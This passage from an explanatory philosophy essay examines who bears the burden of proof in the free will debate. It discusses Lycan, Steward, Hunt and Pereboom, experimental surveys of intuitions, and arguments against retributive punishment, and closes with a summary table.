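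But nobody can yet calculate the physical probabilities for a human choice. If choices did depart from them, neuroscientists would probably not have noticed, so the lack of observed departures is only weak evidence that there are none. Pereboom's argument therefore has to rely mainly on the success of physical laws everywhere else. That success is a good but indirect reason to expect the laws to hold in the brain.

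The argument also does not affect every libertarian. The philosopher Robert Kane, for example, looks for free will in indeterministic brain processes that chaos amplifies, and can accept that choices follow the physical probabilities. The argument is a bigger problem for Caplan, because he says that free choices are not a matter of chance. If they still match the physical probabilities, he needs to explain what the chooser adds.

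## Assigning the burden in the free will dispute

Neither introspection nor brain recordings have shown whether earlier causes determine people's choices. Northcott observes that neither side thinks this counts against its own view. Each side in effect puts the burden of proof on the other. Believers still accept free will because nobody has refuted it, and sceptics still deny it because nobody has confirmed it.

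An undecided listener has no reason to favor either side. To break the stalemate, one side has to give a further reason why the other must argue first.

### Whether compatibilism is the default

The American philosopher William Lycan gives a reason that concerns compatibilism. Many philosophers think compatibilists must explain how free will could exist in a deterministic world. Laura Ekstrom, for instance, wrote in 2000 that the compatibilist "needs a positive argument in favor of the compatibility thesis". Lycan (2003), in *Free Will and the Burden of Proof*, puts the burden on incompatibilists instead. His argument has five steps:

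1. Two claims are compatible if both could be true together.
2. Incompatibilists therefore hold that a deterministic world with free people in it is impossible, which is a stronger claim than that no such world exists.
3. Anyone who says that something is impossible owes an argument, unless the impossibility is obvious.
4. A deterministic world with free people in it is not obviously impossible.
5. So incompatibilists owe an argument, and compatibilism is the default until they give a good one.

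The third step fits many ordinary cases. In *Resisting the Epistemic Argument for Compatibilism*, Todd and Rabern imagine someone asking for a reason to think that water on Earth is compatible with water on Mars. The natural answer is to ask why it shouldn't be. The fourth step is more doubtful, because a free but determined choice sounds like a contradiction to many people.

According to *Prima-facie incompatibilities* (2006), a blog post by someone who attended one of Lycan's classes, Lycan told the class that the impression that two claims are incompatible counts for nothing. He argued that two claims are incompatible only if somebody can deduce the denial of one from the other, so any two claims look compatible until somebody does. The blogger objects that people often see that a claim is true or false before they can prove it, in mathematics as well as philosophy, and that these guesses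 are right more often than chance. Also, under Lycan's own theory of knowledge, people should start by believing whatever seems plausible to them, so someone who finds incompatibilism plausible would have some reason to believe it before hearing any argument.

Aijaz and colleagues point out that Lycan's rule could be about either kind of burden. If it is about the attitudinal burden, it implies that a person may believe without any evidence that free will is compatible with determinism. They call this implication very controversial, and an example from mathematics suggests that it is also false. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, neither the theorem nor its denial was obviously impossible, so the rule would have allowed people to believe that each was possible.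 But mathematical facts could not have been different, so a mathematical claim that could be true is true. People who followed the rule would have had to conclude that the theorem was both true and false.

Lycan could make an exception for mathematics, but he would then need to explain why the rule works elsewhere. A person with no evidence about whether two things are compatible should say "I don't know."

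The rule is more plausible if it is about the dialectical burden. Compatibilists then need not defend their view further until their opponents say something that calls for an answer. But incompatibilists have already done so with the Consequence Argument. They argue that if determinism is true, people have no choice about their actions, because these follow from laws of nature and past events that nobody has any choice about.

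According to *No Easy Compatibilism*, traditional compatibilists reply by denying either that the past is fixed or that the laws of nature are, and both replies have theoretical drawbacks. Even if they were right to wait for incompatibilists to argue first, compatibilists have had the burden of replying since at least the 1970s, when several philosophers published versions of this argument.

Kadri Vihvelin thinks incompatibilists still have the greater burden. According to *Whose argumentative burden, which incompatibilist arguments?*, she holds that both sides must show that free will is possible, but incompatibilists must also show that no deterministic world contains it. Once both sides agree that free will is possible, compatibilists would only need to show that the arguments against them fail. The paper rejects this way of dividing the burden.

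Vihvelin is right that incompatibilists make a claim about every deterministic world, just as someone who denies that there are black swans makes a claim about every swan. But if the incompatibilists' arguments fail, that shows only that philosophers have looked for a contradiction between free will and determinism and not found one, which does not prove compatibilism. How strongly it supports compatibilism depends on how likely philosophers were to find a contradiction if there was one, and they can hardly estimate that.

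### What common sense says about compatibility

Lycan later defended compatibilism by appealing to common sense in the 2019 book *On evidence in philosophy*. According to Ballantyne's review, Lycan compares the plausibility of a philosopher's premises with that of the everyday belief under attack. Lycan thinks common sense always wins these "credibility faceoffs", because the philosopher's argument always depends on some abstract premise that deserves less confidence.

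It is hard to see how this method supports compatibilism. The everyday belief that people act freely conflicts with incompatibilism only when incompatibilism is combined with determinism, so a person can keep the belief by giving up determinism, as libertarians do.

In *Concerns about Lycan's commonsensism*, Bergmann (2022) accepts Lycan's reliance on common sense but argues that his defence of compatibilism fails. He adds that people who share this reliance can plausibly put the burden of proof on compatibilists. Lycan (2022) defends his view in *Replies to Bergmann and Conee*. Bergmann's conclusion would be especially plausible if incompatibilism were part of common sense. Robert Kane thinks it is, and says that ordinary people "have to be talked out of this natural incompatibilism" by philosophers.

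Vihvelin disagrees with both Lycan and Kane. According to *Is Common Sense neither Compatibilist nor Incompatibilist?* (Becklloyd 2021), she thinks common sense includes no belief about whether determinism is true, and therefore none about whether free will is compatible with it. If she is right, neither Lycan nor Kane can win the dispute by appealing to common sense.

A philosopher gains a lot by shifting the burden of proof to an opponent. Ballantyne quotes a remark by Lycan, which Lycan himself called cynical, that whoever does this has the game "99 percent won". So it matters whether ordinary people favour one side.

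### Whether ordinary judgements favour either side

Eddy Nahmias and three other philosophers argue in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (2007) that incompatibilists especially need the support of ordinary people's judgements. They agree with Lycan that a claim of impossibility requires an argument. They also point out that the incompatibilist account of free will requires more of the world than the compatibilist account does.

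One argument that incompatibilists bear the burden of proof uses two imaginary philosophers, Hal and Dave, who disagree about what an action is. Hal says that an action is an event that a person's beliefs and desires cause in the right way. Dave agrees, but adds that those beliefs and desires must not be physical. Dave has not claimed that beliefs are non-physical, only that nobody acts unless they are, but he still needs a reason for this extra condition. Similarly, incompatibilists need a reason for saying that a free choice must be undetermined. This applies to sceptics as well as libertarians, because a sceptic who sets a demanding condition and says that nobody meets it relies on it just as much.

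Nahmias and colleagues rightly note that being demanding does not make a theory less likely to be true. The Consequence Argument is an attempt to give the missing reason for accepting incompatibilism, the more demanding theory. Its premises might persuade people who have no opinion about incompatibilism itself. So incompatibilists can offer such a reason without a survey, though a survey in their favour would help.

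Experiments have not given either side that help. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes one in which Nahmias and others asked people to imagine a supercomputer that infallibly predicts everything anybody will do. A strong majority said that a person who did something wrong, such as rob a bank, still acted of their own free will and deserved blame.

Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe found that whether people think determinism rules out moral responsibility depends on how researchers ask the question. They described a deterministic universe and asked one group whether anybody in it could be morally responsible. Of this group, 86 per cent said no, the incompatibilist answer. They told another group that Bill, a man in the same universe, burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of this second group, 72 per cent held Bill responsible.

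Nichols and Knobe suggest that people's underlying view is incompatibilist and that wanting to punish Bill for his crime distorts their judgement. But later researchers found that emotion does not seem to explain why people judge particular cases differently from general questions.

Compatibilists instead blame the common misunderstanding that people's thoughts have no effect if determinism is true. A strong majority of participants called people free and responsible when researchers described decisions as completely caused by earlier thoughts and desires, but fewer than 20 per cent did when researchers described them as completely caused by events in nerve cells. This fits the compatibilist explanation, but there is evidence that the misunderstanding may result from judging people unfree rather than cause that judgment.

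The most troubling finding for both sides is from a 2020 study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues, who asked people whether someone in a deterministic world could have acted differently. Only 47 per cent of those who read about particular people said no, as did only 32 per cent of those who considered the question in general. Many participants had therefore not accepted that the imaginary world was deterministic in the philosophers' sense. If the same happened in the supercomputer experiment, some of the people who sounded like compatibilists may have been imagining undetermined choices.

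Until researchers sort out these explanations, neither side can use ordinary judgements to shift the burden. Even a clear majority would mainly be evidence about what people mean by "free will". It would not show that free will exists, since common beliefs can be wrong, as some everyday beliefs about physics are.

### Whether agency is more certain than any argument against it

Helen Steward, a British philosopher, starts from something that hardly anyone denies. In *Free Will and External Reality* (2020), Steward gives what she calls the Agency Argument:

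1. If determinism were true, there would be no agents.
2. There are agents.
3. So determinism is not true.

An agent is anyone who does things, such as running a marathon or adding 24 and 73 in their head. Steward chose agency because hard determinists deny free will but seldom deny that people act. She thinks it is almost impossible to doubt the second premise, because anyone who wonders whether they are an agent is already doing something. Scientists who look for evidence of determinism also have to assume that somebody carried out the experiments.

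The argument resembles one that the philosopher G. E. Moore gave in 1939. Moore argued that he had two hands, that if there are hands there is an external world, and so that an external world exists. A sceptic can reverse the argument and say that Moore doesn't know he has hands, because he doesn't know there is an external world. Moore answered that he was more certain that he had hands than he was of any premise the sceptic could offer. Philosophers call a reply a Moorean argument when it claims that a commonplace belief is more certain than any premise used against it.

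Steward directs her version at people who are inclined to accept both her premises but still think the argument must be mistaken. They believe that only scientists can find out whether determinism is true, and that philosophers should not be able to refute it by reasoning alone. Steward replies that she is more certain that there are agents than that only scientists may judge determinism, so she rejects the restriction. The laws of nature might limit what happens without determining all of it, and the fact that people act may be a reason to think so. She accepts that physicists might one day find evidence for determinism, and says that philosophers would then have to reconsider.

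Steward thinks her argument avoids a common complaint about Moore's, which is that his reason for believing in his hands already assumes that there is an external world. Her reason for believing in agents does not assume that determinism is false. This is an advantage, but she admits that her first premise is much more controversial than anything in Moore's argument. Compatibilists with independent reasons for their view will reject it. She hopes to persuade only those who became compatibilists mainly because they did not want their belief in agency to depend on future discoveries in physics.

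A calculation shows how much this concession matters. Suppose someone gives the existence of agents a probability of 0.99 and Steward's first premise, that acting requires undetermined choices, a probability of 0.4. The argument then guarantees only that the probability that determinism is false is at least 0.99 + 0.4 − 1, or 0.39. Being almost certain that people act cannot make up for doubt about the first premise, so Steward still has to argue for it, as she does in earlier work.

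The American philosopher David Lewis reached the opposite conclusion from nearly the same starting point. As Todd and Rabern reconstruct his argument, we know we are free, but for all we know everything is determined in advance. So for all we know we are both free and determined, and Lewis infers that freedom and determinism are compatible.

Todd and Rabern reply that "for all we know" can mean two things. People who have not checked Wiles's proof can't be certain that Fermat's last theorem is true, so in one sense it may be false for all they know. It does not follow that it could have been false, because perfect reasoning would rule that out. Similarly, incompatibilists can admit that they are unsure whether determinism is true and still hold that perfect reasoning would rule out free people in a deterministic world. Peter van Inwagen, who defends the Consequence Argument, says he would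 give up incompatibilism if scientists showed that determinism is true. Todd and Rabern think he can consistently say this and remain an incompatibilist for now.

But they also say that libertarians face an "evidential mismatch", because introspection and moral reflection seem to be the wrong tools for learning about the laws of physics. A libertarian who believes in God might answer that God would have chosen laws that leave room for free will. Another might say that human behaviour has laws of its own, which physics does not settle, and that people's experience of choosing is evidence about those laws. The first answer requires an argument for God, and the second requires an argument that human behaviour is independent of physics and that people could sense whether the laws of behaviour fix their choices.

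Because it is certain that people act, anyone who denies that people ever act bears the burden of proof. That certainty doesn't settle whether Steward or Lewis is right about determinism, and each of them must argue for the inference from the fact that people act to a conclusion about determinism.

### Whether widespread belief is evidence

William Hunt treats widespread belief in free will as evidence that it exists. In *A consensus gentium Argument* (the Latin means "agreement of the people"), he starts with a probability of 0.5 that free will exists. He then estimates that widespread belief among people who know the debate is 1.5 to 3 times as probable if free will exists as if it does not. This raises the probability that free will exists to between 0.60 and 0.75.

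Hunt acknowledges that any precise likelihood ratio would be somewhat arbitrary. The result also depends on the prior. A sceptic who initially gave free will a probability of 0.1 would end up between about 0.14 and 0.25, and so could accept all of Hunt's evidence and still think free will improbable.

Hunt's evidence comes from two surveys of philosophers, because he thinks most of the public doesn't know the debate well enough. In the 2020 survey, 1,758 philosophers answered the question about free will. About 59 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 per cent libertarianism and 11 per cent no free will. Hunt also counts as undecided thousands of people who did not answer. He has no good reason to, since a philosopher may skip a question, or a whole survey, without being undecided about free will. This mistake makes the average level of belief look closer to 0.5, but there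 would be a majority without it.

The likelihood ratio is a bigger problem. Hunt defines free will as the capacity to make reasoned choices between alternatives without compulsion or coercion, and he intends this definition to suit both compatibilists and libertarians. If nobody could make such choices, it would be surprising that so many philosophers think people can. So the consensus is some evidence for free will in the compatibilist sense, which is not what Caplan and Sapolsky are arguing about.

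Now suppose the question is whether any choices are undetermined. Most of the believers in Hunt's surveys are compatibilists, who don't think free will requires undetermined choices. They would probably say that people have free will whether or not earlier causes fix every choice. Libertarians, who think free will does require undetermined choices, often rely on the feeling of choosing, and people might well have the same feeling if their choices were determined. Belief in free will would then be about equally common either way, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and a prior of 0.5 would stay close to 0.5.

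Hunt answers that people have evolved a tendency to believe what is true, because animals that form true beliefs about food and predators survive longer. This is a good reason to trust people about predators, since an animal that wrongly thinks there is no lion nearby may die. But Horgan and Timmons's point about the experience of choosing also applies to beliefs, because being right about whether choices have determining causes has no obvious survival value.

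People may also have motives for believing in free will. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites evidence that a desire to punish wrongdoers can cause people to believe in it. If so, the belief could be common even if it were false. That evidence is not specifically about philosophers, but philosophers' views are not independent of one another. Todd and Rabern report that in the earlier survey, 50.8 per cent of libertarians believed in God, compared with 14.6 per cent of philosophers in general. If many philosophers accept free will for the same religious reason, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached the view separately.

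Hunt therefore does not shift the burden to people who deny undetermined choices. He would first have to explain why philosophers would be less likely to believe in free will if every choice were determined.

### The burden on those who punish

Benjamin Vilhauer, Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso argue against retribution by pointing to the harm a mistake would do. Retribution means punishing people because they deserve to suffer for what they did, apart from any good the punishment may bring. Courts also consider consequences, such as whether an offender is likely to reform, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they justify imprisonment largely by what offenders deserve.

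The argument starts from the premises that punishment seriously harms people and that anyone who deliberately harms another person needs a justification that meets a high standard. Vilhauer suggests the standard courts use for guilt, proof beyond reasonable doubt. Defenders of retribution say that offenders deserve the harm, which is true only if offenders had the kind of free will that desert requires. Philosophers have reasonable doubts about whether anyone has it. So, until somebody removes those doubts, the state should not punish people on the ground that they deserve it.

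If punishing someone who does not deserve it is a hundred times as bad as sparing someone who does, the probability that an offender deserves punishment must exceed about 0.99 to justify punishing them. Even if Hunt's highest figure of 0.75 were right, and applied to this kind of free will, it would be far too low. A judge could then reasonably believe that offenders probably have free will and still refuse to punish them for retribution.

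One reply is that reasonable doubt is a standard for the facts of a case. Jurors have to be sure that the defendant committed the crime, but not that the moral theory behind the criminal law is correct. However, the standard exists to protect people from punishment they don't deserve, and a mistake about free will can lead to such punishment just as a mistake about the facts can. The reply is better as a warning that the argument may prove too much, since few laws would survive if somebody had to prove their moral basis beyond reasonable doubt.

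The argument might also rule out punishing people to deter others, because it is controversial whether the state may harm one person to benefit another. Pereboom and Caruso compare confining dangerous offenders with quarantining people who carry a serious infection. Carriers have done nothing to deserve confinement, but most people think the state may confine them to protect others if it harms them no more than necessary. The comparison supports confining people who remain dangerous more than it supports punishing someone who is unlikely to offend again.

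Defenders of retribution can also dispute how serious each kind of mistake is. Hunt cites the philosopher Daniel McDermott, who compares a crime to a debt that the offender owes the victim and settles through punishment. On that view, letting a guilty person go wrongs the victim. If this wrong were as serious as punishing someone who does not deserve it, the threshold would fall to one half. Few people think the two are equally serious, given the saying about a hundred guilty people going free, but the threshold depends on a moral judgement that both sides have to defend.

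Compatibilists can also reply that a person deserves punishment for an uncoerced crime committed for their own reasons, whether or not determinism is true. This changes what they have to show, and *Compatibilism and retributivist desert moral responsibility* agrees with Pereboom that they have the burden of accounting for this basic kind of desert. If their account is meant to justify prison, it has to meet the same high standard.

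This argument concerns what the state should do. If it succeeds, judges should stop punishing people on the ground that they deserve it, but the argument does not settle whether free will is real. A sceptic who claims that free will is unreal must give evidence for it. The high standard also does not apply to people who discuss free will without punishing anyone.

Some people worry that telling the public there is no free will might make people behave worse. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that early experiments suggested this, but that there is serious doubt about whether the results can be replicated. Even if the danger were real, it would not make free will more likely to exist.

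### Who owes what

Caplan and Sapolsky make several claims about free will, and who bears the burden of proof depends on the claim. All parties need evidence for whatever they believe. The table below shows who should present their evidence first to a listener who wants the truth and has no view yet.

Caplan says that some choices are undetermined, and Sapolsky says that none are. Both bear the burden of proof, because neither claim is plausible enough at the outset to stand without support. Sapolsky has more to prove if he says that there is no free will of any kind, because he then has to reject the compatibilist kinds too.

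| Claim | Who should argue first | What they owe | What the other side then owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sometimes make uncoerced choices for their own reasons | Whoever denies it | A reason to doubt everyday examples, such as choosing a coat | An answer to that reason; in a disputed case, evidence about threats or compulsion |
| Some choices are not determined by earlier causes | Whoever asserts it, and equally whoever asserts that all choices are determined | Evidence that would be less likely if the claim were false | An explanation of that evidence; a listener who only doubts both claims owes no rival theory |
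| There is no free will of any kind | Whoever asserts it | An argument against compatibilist free will as well as undetermined choice | A defence of at least one kind of free will |
| Free will is incompatible with determinism | Whoever asserts it | An argument that the two cannot exist together, such as the Consequence Argument | A reason to reject one of its premises or its reasoning |
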